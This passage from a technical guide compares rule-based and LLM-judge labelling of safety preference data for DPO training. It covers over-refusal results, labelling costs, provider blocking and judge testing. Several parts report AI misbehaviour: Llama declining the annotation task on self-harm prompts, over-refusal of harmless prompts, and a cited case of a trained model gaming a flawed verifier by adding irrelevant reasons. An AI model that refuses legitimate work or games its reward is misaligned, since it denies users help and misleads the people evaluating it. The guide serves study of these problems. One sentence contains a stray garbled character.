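The most direct way to compare the two kinds of judge is to have both label the same pairs and then train the same model on each set of labels. Lyu and Rahmani did this with safety data in October 2026. The model trained on the rule labels refused harmless prompts about 5 percentage points less often than the one trained on the language model's labels, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. This result is hard to explain because of how the two sets of labels differ.

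### From fields to a label

Lyu and Rahmani call their method Symbolic Preference Labeling. Llama-3.3-70B fills in ten fields and never picks a winner. Six fields describe the prompt:

- its topic
- whether it has a learning, historical or fictional framing (one field each)
- whether it asks for a specific method
- whether it asks for step-by-step instructions

The other four fields record whether the response is mainly a refusal, gives substantive information, includes caveats, or points to sources of help. The model fills in the prompt fields once, from the prompt alone, so both responses in a pair have the same values for those fields.

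Eight hand-written rules then give each response a verdict, and a fixed ranking from 4 (best) to 0 (worst) decides the pair. Most of the rules fit in a small table:

| Request | Substantive answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Benign topic | Helpful compliance (4) | Unjustified refusal (1) |
| Sensitive topic, asks for a method or steps | Harmful compliance (0) | Justified refusal (3) |
| Sensitive topic, no method or steps, but a learning, historical or fictional framing | Helpful compliance (4) | Unjustified refusal (1) |
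| Sensitive topic, none of these | No rule | No rule |

A response that neither refuses nor informs counts as partial compliance (2) on any topic. Another rule covers some refusals on self-harm that direct the user to help. Pairs that the rules don't cover and tied pairs get no label.

In the second row, the rules label a safe partial answer to a dangerous request as harmful compliance and rank it below a flat refusal, because no field records whether the information itself is harmful.

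### One recorded derivation

This is the stored record for the pair about attorney advertising described earlier:

| Field | Response that answers | Response that declines |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Benign | Benign |
| Historical framing | Yes | Yes |
| Learning framing, fictional framing, method, steps | No | No |
| Refusal | No | Yes |
| Substantive information | Yes | No |
| Caveats | No | Yes |
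| Points to help | No | No |
| Verdict | Helpful compliance (4) | Unjustified refusal (1) |

The answer beats the refusal by 4 to 1. If Llama had wrongly recorded the topic as illegal activity, the label would have stayed the same because of the historical framing. If it had also recorded a request for a method, the answer's score would have dropped to 0, the refusal's would have risen to 3, and the label would have reversed. If it had recorded the wrong topic and no historical framing, the pair would have received no label.

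### What the solver checked

Lyu and Rahmani encoded the rules in Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Of the 28 pairs of rules, 25 give different verdicts, and Z3 showed that the two rules in such a pair can't both apply to the same response. Each rule can apply to at least one combination of fields. A second version of the rules, written without Z3, gave the same verdict as the first on each of the 5,120 possible combinations.

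No rule covers 476 of those combinations. Most involve topics outside the listed categories, but the rest include plain questions on sensitive subjects. For example, "Why are some chemical reactions dangerous?" is on a sensitive topic but doesn't ask for a method or have an explicit learning framing, because general curiosity doesn't count as one under the instructions. The rules would give no verdict on either an answer or a refusal, so the method can't produce training pairs from many of the borderline questions that matter for over-refusal.

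The rules labelled 465 of the 481 pairs (97%), but this is weak evidence of how many they would label in an unfiltered set, because the 481 pairs came from a set that an earlier run of the same rules had already labelled.

### Agreement with human raters

The solver can't detect whether Llama filled in the fields correctly. To test the prompt fields, the study had six people annotate 200 prompts and used their most common answer as the reference. The last column uses a version of kappa for several raters.

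| Field | Agreement with reference | Kappa with reference | False positives | False negatives | Kappa among raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 79% | 0.72 | – | – | 0.83 |
| Learning framing | 78% | 0.48 | 36 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Historical framing | 97% | 0.71 | 6 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Fictional framing | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Specific method | 94% | 0.87 | 9 | 2 | 0.46 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 76% | 0.46 | 43 | 0 | 0.45 |

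The topic score understates Llama's accuracy. The raters had only four topics to choose from and Llama had ten, which accounts for 30 of its 40 mismatches. Most of the rules depend on whether a topic is benign or sensitive, and Llama matched the raters on that distinction for 173 of 187 prompts (93%).

The two weak fields are a bigger concern because nearly all their errors are in the same direction. Llama recorded a request for steps on 73 prompts, while the raters found 30. On a sensitive topic, a false "yes" in this field can cause the rules to classify a harmless question as one to refuse. The error has no effect if the prompt also asks for a method, and Lyu and Rahmani didn't measure how often it reverses a label.

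Llama returned no usable fields for eight prompts. Each time, it declined the task and encouraged the user to seek help, as if it were talking to a person in crisis. All eight were among the 22 self-harm prompts marked as harmful, so the failure rate was 4% overall but 36% in that group. These failures removed no training pairs, because Llama filled in the fields for all 356 prompts in the training pool. A developer with many serious self-harm prompts could lose a large share of them.

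The test has two other weaknesses. Lyu and Rahmani had already used these 200 prompts while developing the method. Also, nobody checked the response fields, even though every label depends on which response Llama recorded as the refusal.

### Where the two sets of labels differ

For the comparison, the same Llama-3.3-70B judged the responses directly. It read the prompt with one response at a time and chose one of the five verdicts. Its instructions described each of the eight rules in one sentence but left out the definitions of the fields. The same ranking then turned its two verdicts into a label.

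The judge ranked both responses equally on 22 of the 465 pairs, which left 443. The two labellers agreed on 350 of these and chose opposite winners on 93.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Rule labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful compliance | Unjustified refusal | 357 | 124 |
| Helpful compliance | Justified refusal | 0 | 295 |
| Justified refusal | Harmful compliance | 84 | 8 |
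| Other combinations | | 2 | 16 |

The second row shows that the judge was inconsistent. Under the rules, no single reading of a prompt can make answering it helpful and refusing it justified. The judge labelled 295 pairs this way, probably because it interpreted the prompt separately for each response and rated each response as reasonable. The answer won in all of these pairs because the ranking puts helpful compliance first.

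The rules preferred a refusal on 84 pairs, but the judge did so on only 11. If the two agreed on which response in each pair was the refusal, these totals imply that the judge reversed 83 of those 84 labels and only 10 of the other 359. The disagreement is therefore systematic and falls almost entirely on requests that the rules treat as dangerous, where the judge's labels train the model to comply.

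### How many labels must be wrong

A pair has only two possible labels. When the labellers disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, unless the responses are equally good. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Their error rates therefore satisfy

rule error rate + judge error rate = 93/443 + 2 × (share of pairs that both get wrong)

The first term is 21%, so the two error rates add up to at least 21%, and at least one labeller is wrong on 10.5% of pairs or more. The total could be much higher, because both labellers rely on the same model and may share its mistakes.

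No person labelled the pairs, so the study can't show how many errors each labeller made. Only 60 of the 443 pairs use prompts from collections of harmful requests, so at least 24 of the 84 refusals the rules preferred were on prompts from sources that are benign or prone to over-refusal. If those prompts are harmless, the rules got at least 24 labels wrong. The language model preferred something other than a refusal on at least 49 of the 60 pairs with prompts from the harmful collections. Some of those labels may be correct, because a reply to a harmful request can be safe without being a refusal. Both labellers probably made a substantial number of errors.

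Hand-labelling the 93 disputed pairs would show which labeller is more accurate on this set. For example, if people agreed with the rules on 60 of them, the rules would have at least 33 errors (7%) and the language model at least 60 (14%). Hand-labelling a sample of the other 350 pairs would give an estimate of how many errors the two share.

### Training on both sets

Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, with DPO on each set of labels. They ran five random seeds per set and tested the models on OR-Bench's harmless and toxic prompts.

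| Share of prompts refused | Rule labels | Judge labels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 40.47% | 45.58% | −5.11 points (−5.53 to −4.69) |
| Toxic | 85.01% | 84.76% | +0.24 points (−0.10 to 0.59) |

The difference on harmless prompts is about 67 of the 1,319 prompts, and it was between 4.7 and 5.5 percentage points for every seed. The intervals cover only the variation between seeds. A different sample of harmless prompts would add a standard error of at most about 2 points, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the difference. A different set of training pairs might still change it.

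The model trained on the judge's labels refused more harmless prompts than the other model, which is surprising because those labels favoured answering on nearly every pair. It also refused toxic prompts about as often as the other model, although its labels had favoured complying with most of the dangerous requests in the training data.

Lyu and Rahmani don't explain this. One possible explanation is likelihood displacement. Training on the judge's labels lowers the probability of roughly 430 refusals written by Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 359 under the rule labels, and some of that probability may have moved to refusals in Gemma's own words. Another possible explanation is that the model can satisfy almost all of the judge's labels by simply favouring answers, so the loss would fall sooner and later updates would be weaker. The log-probabilities of Gemma's own refusals during training would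 help to test the first explanation, and the loss curves would help to test the second.

Neither the main text nor the appendices report how often Gemma refused before training, which makes any explanation harder to test. Both sets of labels may have reduced over-refusal, both may have increased it, or they may have moved it in opposite directions. Training was also light, with 168 updates per run, so the high refusal rate on toxic prompts may mostly reflect what Gemma had already learned.

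### Limits of the comparison

The choice of pairs favours the rules. Lyu and Rahmani used only prompts for which both labellers had a usable pair, but they took the pairs from the rule labeller's set. They then dropped any pair that the rules couldn't decide under the final prompt fields. A judge that selected its own pairs might have produced a quite different dataset.

The set is also unbalanced, since the rules prefer an answer to a refusal in 81% of the pairs. Qwen wrote many of the rejected refusals under an instruction to decline anything sensitive, even if it was educational. The two responses in such pairs differ sharply, so the study gives little evidence of how the labellers compare when the responses are more alike.

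The refusal rates come from searching the first 400 characters of each response for patterns such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". Like the keyword judges discussed earlier, this method misses indirect refusals and can flag a sympathetic answer. If the judge-trained model merely used more stock phrases, it would appear to refuse more. The lengths of the responses suggest that the change in behaviour is at least partly real. Across the five seeds, the rule-trained models gave about 340 fewer detected refusals on harmless prompts, and about 300 more of their responses reached the 200-token limit. Refusals are usually short, so replacing them with answers would be expected to produce more long responses.

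That limit cut off 71% of the rule-trained models' responses to harmless prompts and 66% of the judge-trained models' responses. The cutoffs shouldn't affect the refusal counts much, since the detector checks only the opening. But many responses were incomplete, and nobody graded them for quality or safety. When a response to a toxic prompt is counted as "not refused", it may offer a safe alternative or give dangerous instructions.

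Finally, the judge was a compressed copy of a 2024 model that ran locally, scored responses one at a time and gave no reasoning. A current API-hosted model that compared both responses side by side would not interpret the same prompt differently for each response, and it might agree with the rules more or less often.

A local judge can be at least as good for training as an API-hosted one. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) describes DPO runs with labels from GPT-4o and others with labels from a 32-billion-parameter model specially trained as a judge. On AlignBench, a test of general quality graded by GPT-4o, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 7.68, and the one trained on the specialised judge's labels scored higher. The judge in Lyu and Rahmani's study had no such special training.

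### Other comparisons

No published study appears to have trained models with DPO on the same safety pairs, labelled once by rules and once by an API-hosted judge. The closest studies differ in the task, the training method or the kind of judge.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) also uses DPO and one local model for both methods. Qwen2.5-72B scored responses either directly or item by item against a checklist for the request, with code to verify some items. The model trained on checklist labels met 84.1% of the requirements in InFoBench, a test of instruction following. The model trained on direct scores met 76.1%, down from 78.1% before training. This supports splitting a judgement into narrow questions, but the paper also finds that checklist scores align poorly with safety preferences.

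In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) used labels from GPT-4, an API-hosted judge. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 small scoring programs, and a committee of the best ones relabelled 20,000 pairs from each of two general datasets. The team then trained reward models, rather than DPO models, on each set of labels.

| Dataset and labeller | Accuracy on test pairs labelled by GPT-4 | RewardBench average | RewardBench safety |
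|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, GPT-4 | 97.2% | 52.2% | 46.0% |
| Prometheus, programs | 92.2% | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | 90.2% | 57.5% | 58.2% |
| JudgeLM, programs | 82.8% | 61.6% | 61.0% |

The programs do better on both RewardBench measures, but guessing would score 50% there, so none of these models is a dependable judge of safety. The programs rated qualities such as relevance, readability and completeness, which a detailed answer to a harmful request can also have. GPT-4 leads on the test pairs, which is unsurprising because it supplied the correct answers.

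*Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025), an earlier version of the project, reported less favourable results for programs. Reward models trained on labels from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 did much better on ordinary chat and reasoning than those trained on program labels, which did better only on difficult chat, and only for two of three datasets. Training on program labels for Prometheus lowered the base model's safety score by 2.7%, even though some of the programs checked for hate speech and harmful content.

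Reinforcement learning studies also don't consistently favour one kind of judge. In mathematics, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) finds that rule-based checks often reject correct answers, while model-based checks are more accurate on fixed tests but easier for the trained model to exploit. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found a case where a flawed rule did more harm than a language model judge. They trained a model to explain access-control decisions, a task where a program can compute exactly which reasons are relevant. One simplified rule checked only whether the cited reasons were sufficient, so the model learned to add irrelevant reasons. Its score under that rule reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. A language model judge didn't cause this harm, because its errors mostly left the ranking of explanations unchanged.

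## Cost, access and repeatability

Accuracy doesn't consistently favour rules or language models, so the choice of judge often comes down to practical matters.

| | Rules applied to the text | Local model | API-hosted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Time to write and maintain the rules | Hardware and setup | Tokens |
| Harmful material | No obstacle | The model may decline, but the developer controls how it runs | The provider may block the text or suspend the account |
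| Rerunning the judge years later | Identical labels | Nearly identical labels, given the same weights and software | Possible only while the provider offers the same version |

Rules that work on attributes extracted by a model have the same costs and access problems as that model.

### What it costs to label 10,000 pairs

Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that averages somewhat less than an English word. The bill for a pairwise judge is

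cost = pairs × presentation orders × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

If each call has 1,500 input tokens for the instructions, the prompt and both responses, judging 10,000 pairs in both orders takes 20,000 calls and 30 million input tokens. If the judge writes 300 tokens per call, the output is 6 million tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in December 2026, so the job costs 30 × $2 + 6 × $10 = $120.

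| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Verdict only, 10 output tokens | Short explanation, 300 tokens | Long reasoning, 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $3 | $6 | $33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $62 | $120 | $660 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $248 | $480 | $2,640 |

OpenAI charges the same as Anthropic at all three levels. Its *Flagship models* page lists GPT-6.2 Sol at the same price as Sonnet and GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable, and GPT-6 Luna costs the same as Haiku. Both companies halve the price for batch jobs, which don't return results immediately. Labelling for DPO is rarely urgent, so most developers can take the discount.

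After the choice of model, reasoning affects the bill most. A long policy in the prompt adds little if the provider caches it, storing the repeated text and charging less to reuse it. A 5,000-token safety policy in every Sonnet call would add $200 at the normal rate but about $10 at the cached rate.

Earlier objections to the cost of API-hosted judges may no longer apply. Quan and colleagues chose a local classifier over GPT-4o partly because they considered about 20,000 paid calls too expensive. OpenAI's *Pricing*, an older price list, gives GPT-4o prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, their job would have cost about $130, even with 2,500 input tokens per call. It would cost about $5 with GPT-6 Luna.

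A local model can be just as cheap. If a rented graphics processor costs $3 an hour and completes one judgement a second (both invented figures), 20,000 judgements take under six hours and cost about $17. Setting up the model may cost more than running it.

For simple tasks, a local model may give much the same labels as an API-hosted one. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of refusals in English and five Indic languages, a local Gemma-4-31B and GPT-6 Luna labelled the same 7,200 responses and agreed with a kappa of 0.88. If refusals and compliant responses were about equally common, the two models disagreed on roughly 6% of the responses.

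### The labour behind rules

Rules cost almost nothing to run, but someone has to write them. Judging 10,000 pairs with Sonnet costs $120, which pays for an hour and a half of work at an assumed $80 an hour. If a set of rules takes 40 hours longer to develop than a judge prompt, the extra work costs $3,200. The rules then become cheaper than Fable after about 67,000 pairs, than Sonnet after 267,000, and than Haiku after 5.3 million. Few safety datasets are large enough for rules to save money under these assumptions.

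Rules also need maintenance because responses vary in ways the rules' writers didn't expect. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) used DPO to teach a model which instructions to follow when sources conflict. The rejected responses had to follow the wrong instruction, but the model writing them sometimes refused. A length check removed the shortest refusals, but polite ones such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" passed. Bolliger and Jäger then added a second check for refusal patterns and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the responses that matched.

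A judge prompt also needs maintenance, especially after the model changes, but it can often handle new wording without a new rule.

### Using keywords first and a model second

A cascade sends easy cases to a cheap judge and the rest to an expensive one. In Quan and colleagues' refusal test, for example, the keyword list flags 57 of the 200 responses as refusals, 4 of them wrongly. A developer who accepted those 57 labels and sent the other 143 responses to GPT-4o would avoid 28.5% of the paid calls.

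GPT-4o made 12 errors on the full set. The published totals don't show how many were among the 143 unflagged responses, so the cascade would make between 4 and 16 errors. Four is unlikely, because all of GPT-4o's errors would have to be among the 57 flagged responses, including 10 missed refusals that contain stock phrases. If GPT-4o missed only indirect refusals, the cascade would make 14 to 16 errors, for an accuracy of 92% or 93%, compared with 94% for GPT-4o alone.

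The saving is larger for preference pairs, because the keyword list is enough to label a pair when it flags only one response. The next table extends the earlier calculation to pairs with one refusal and one compliant response. It again assumes that GPT-4o misses only indirect refusals and that errors on the two responses are otherwise independent.

| Method | Pairs sent to GPT-4o | Correct | Reversed | Still tied |
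|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 0% | 54% | 2% | 44% |
| Keywords, then GPT-4o for ties | 44% | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-4o only | 100% | 88% | 0.2% | 12% |

The cascade recovers most of the pairs that keywords alone would lose. However, it keeps every reversed label from the keyword stage, because those pairs never reach the model. For 10,000 pairs, the cascade would produce about 165 more reversed labels than GPT-4o alone.

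The價 of the model determines whether the saving is worth those errors. At the Sonnet price of $120 per 10,000 pairs, the cascade saves about $67, or 41 cents for each additional reversed label. At the Haiku price, it saves about $3.40, or 2 cents per label. A person who earns $30 an hour and checks one pair a minute costs 50 cents a pair, and would have to check many pairs to find each error. At current prices, a keyword stage is hard to justify for a dataset of this size. It makes more sense for millions of pairs, or with a phrase list that has almost no false alarms on the developer's own data.

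A rule-based judge also works badly when many pairs contain two refusals, because it often picks a winner where the language model might have labelled the pair a tie.

A cheap language model is usually a better first stage. Haiku could judge all 10,000 pairs in both orders for $6, and Fable could judge only the pairs where Haiku's two verdicts differ. If they differ on 9% of pairs, the median rate Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench, the second stage costs $43 and the total is $49, compared with $480 for Fable alone. This method would still miss any bias that makes Haiku wrong in both orders.

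### When a provider blocks the data

Safety datasets contain text that providers try to keep off their services. A judge has to read the harmful request and, in many pairs, a response that complies with it. A provider's filter may not distinguish a developer who wants that response labelled bad from a user who wants the information.

To check their DPO data, Bolliger and Jäger asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score a 15% sample of the conflict pairs. Google's input filter blocked some examples that involved violations of platform policy, the highest of their five levels of instruction, even though the judges' instructions explained that the data was deliberately adversarial. Those pairs received only GPT-4o's verdict, which didn't count towards the decision to keep or discard them, so the check was weakest on some of the most serious violations.

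A provider can also close the account. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that submitting harmful queries for judgement frequently led to account suspensions, which made large runs impractical and could bias the sample by interrupting them. It gives this as one reason for leaving proprietary models out of the study. If a script works through a dataset one category at a time, a suspension leaves the later categories without labels. If the pairs are shuffled first, those labelled before an interruption are closer to a random sample.

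Shuffling doesn't help with blocked inputs, because a filter blocks some categories more than others. In this invented example, it blocks 0.5% of pairs with harmless prompts, 5% of those with ordinary harmful prompts, and 40% of those with the most dangerous prompts:

| Prompt | Pairs sent | Blocked | Labelled | Share of dataset before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 5,000 | 25 | 4,975 | 50% | 53% |
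| Ordinary harmful | 4,000 | 200 | 3,800 | 40% | 41% |
| Most dangerous | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 10% | 6% |

Only 6% of all pairs are missing, which would be easy to overlook in a log, but the most dangerous category has lost 40% of its pairs. The loss is also uneven within that category. Suppose 700 of its 1,000 pairs include a response with dangerous details, and all 400 blocked pairs are among them. The share of pairs that contrast dangerous compliance with something better then falls from 70% to 50%. These pairs give the clearest training signal about what the model must not write.

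The script's treatment of missing verdicts can make this worse. In one experiment by Yang, Hou and Yang, the software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict. If a labelling script did the same with blocked calls and shuffled the order of the responses, about half of the labels for the blocked pairs would be wrong. In the example, blocked calls alone would give the most dangerous category a noise rate of 20%, but would raise the rate for the whole dataset by only 3 percentage points. A script should record a blocked call as missing rather than as a vote.

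Developers have several ways to label the blocked pairs:

- A local model can judge them. It may also decline, as Llama did with some self-harm prompts in Lyu and Rahmani's study, but the developer can reword the instructions or read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly.
- A keyword rule can settle pairs in which one response is an obvious refusal and the other clearly complies.
- People can label the rest, with suitable support for anyone who reads disturbing material.

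If a different judge labels the blocked pairs, its biases affect only the most harmful prompts. The developer should therefore also run that judge on a few hundred pairs that the main judge labelled, to check whether the two apply the same standard.

Some models require the provider's permission. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, needed Anthropic's approval to include one additional model. OpenAI lists versions of GPT-6 for cybersecurity and life sciences under "Trusted Access". The cybersecurity version costs $20 and $100 per million tokens, so the standard job of 10,000 pairs would cost $1,200. Anyone considering it should test whether it judges harmful material more readily than the ordinary models.

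### Terms of use and data retention

Before sending any data, a developer should check whether the provider allows customers to train other models on its model's outputs. Large providers have generally prohibited using outputs to develop competing models. A preference label is an output, and DPO uses it to train a model, so the prohibition could apply even though the judge wrote none of the training text. Whether a model counts as a competitor depends on the wording of the contract, so the developer should get written confirmation from the provider and save a dated copy of the terms. Licences for open-weight models may also restrict how people use the models' outputs.

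The second question is how long the provider keeps the submitted text and who may read it. This matters if the prompts come from real users or the responses contain dangerous instructions. Policies can differ for text that a safety filter has flagged, and a safety dataset will contain a lot of such text. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge 10% more on recent models for processing in a particular region, but that option doesn't necessarily determine how long they keep the text.

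Rules and local models avoid sending the data to an outside company, which may be enough to rule out an API for confidential material.

### Repeating the labels later

DPO trains on stored labels, so a trained model doesn't change when a provider retires the judge. Retirement becomes a problem when the developer later wants to add pairs, investigate a suspicious label or run a second round of training, because the new labels will come from a judge with different biases.

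A model's name may not identify the version. OpenAI's older price list includes two aliases ending in "latest", which the company says it will point to newer models as it releases them. The same list has separate entries for "gpt-4o" and "gpt-4o-2024-05-13", at different prices, so recording only "gpt-4o" leaves the version ambiguous. Fine-tuned judges also depend on the provider. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users and will keep existing fine-tuned models available only until it deprecates their base models.

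A developer can keep a copy of a judge whose weights are open. For example, anyone can still rerun gpt-oss-120b, which scored the preference pairs for LLM-jp-4. To repeat the results exactly, they would also need the same software, settings and numerical precision, and even then a few close verdicts may change.

For rules that read the text directly, the developer only has to save the code and phrase list. For rules that use a model's attributes, the developer only has to save the attributes, as Lyu and Rahmani did. The developer can then also apply a corrected rule to the old pairs.

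A team using an API-hosted judge has to rely on its logs to check results later, because it doesn't have the model itself. Yang, Hou and Yang ran into this problem in an experiment where pairs of judges debated a verdict. Some debates raised accuracy by as much as 32 percentage points, but the software had saved only the verdicts, not the full responses or a record of which responses it had failed to read. Without running everything again, they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much came from the fallback rule for unreadable responses.

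| What to save for each call | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, including the order of the responses | Position bias and mistakes in the instructions |
| Exact model version, provider, date and time | Whether the judge changed during the run |
| Temperature, reasoning level and output limit | Whether different settings explain a difference |
| Raw response, with token probabilities if available | Whether the script read the verdict correctly |
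| Errors, blocks and retries | Which categories have missing labels |
| Final label and the rule that produced it | How the script handled ties and conflicting orders |

For 20,000 calls of the size in the cost example, all of this takes up roughly 150 megabytes as plain text.

The developer can use the log to understand an old label, but not to label new pairs. Before switching judges, the developer should have the new judge label a few hundred of the old pairs and count how many labels change in each category. If the new judge reverses many labels on harmless prompts, combining its labels with the old ones would train the model on contradictory preferences. Relabelling the whole dataset may then be better, and at current prices it is often affordable.

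### Testing a judge before training

A test on the developer's own pairs is more informative than a published accuracy figure. It has five steps:

1. Draw at least 200 pairs with harmful prompts and 200 with harmless ones, at random within each group and with a different prompt for each pair. Add a separate group of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.
2. Have two people label every pair without seeing the judge's verdict, and let them declare a tie.
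3. Run the judge exactly as in the full job, with the same orders, settings and script.
4. For each group, count the correct labels, reversals, abstentions and blocked calls.
5. Read every reversal and look for a feature that several of them share.

Here is an invented result, after leaving out pairs that people called ties:

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 170 | 155 | 325 |
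| Reversed | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Abstained | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Blocked | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Noise rate among labelled pairs | 3% | 16% | 10% |

The separate columns show that the judge often favours refusals of harmless prompts and that the provider blocks a tenth of the harmful ones. These are different problems, but in the total they look like 10% noise in the judge. An overall accuracy of 325 out of 400, or 81%, would also lump reversed labels together with missing ones.

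The 95% interval for a noise rate ε measured on n pairs is roughly

ε ± 1.96 × √(ε(1 − ε)/n)

If a judge has a 10% error rate on 200 pairs, the 95% interval is about ±4 percentage points. If half the pairs are harmful and half harmless, the interval for each half is about ±6 points, so each group needs its own 200 pairs. Smaller tests give much less precise estimates. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three automatic judges matched the human majority on 45 of 50 responses, with a 95% interval of 79% to 96%. In all five mismatches, the panel called the response a refusal, while the human annotators decided two to one that it wasn't.

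A sample of difficult cases finds errors faster than a random one. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), one author labelled 100 responses without seeing the name of the model or the judges' verdicts. Most came from types that seemed likely to cause errors, such as long refusals and responses without refusal keywords. The two automatic judges disagreed on 11 responses. On the other 89, they matched the human label 81 times, and seven of the eight errors were compliant responses that they had counted as refusals or partial answers. A sample like this can reveal the direction of a bias, but it overstates the noise rate of the full dataset, so a developer also needs a random sample to estimate that rate.

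A second automatic judge can't replace human labels. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Gemma and GPT-6 Luna agreed with a kappa of at least 0.86 in every language, but when a native speaker reviewed 320 of Gemma's Telugu labels, the kappa between the speaker and Gemma was 0.56. The two comparisons used different samples, but the gap suggests that the judges shared many errors. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 labels the speaker rejected, which is a good reason to test on many prompts rather than on many responses to a few.

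The developer can also use the same human labels to compare two judges. Only the pairs on which exactly one judge is right should count, because the others don't show which judge is more accurate. For example, judge A alone might be right on 20 pairs and judge B alone on 8. If the judges were equally accurate, a difference at least that large would arise about 4% of the time.

Most of the test's cost is human time. At two minutes a pair, one person needs more than 13 hours to label 400 pairs, and two people who each label all of them need twice that in total. Running Sonnet on the same pairs costs less than $5.
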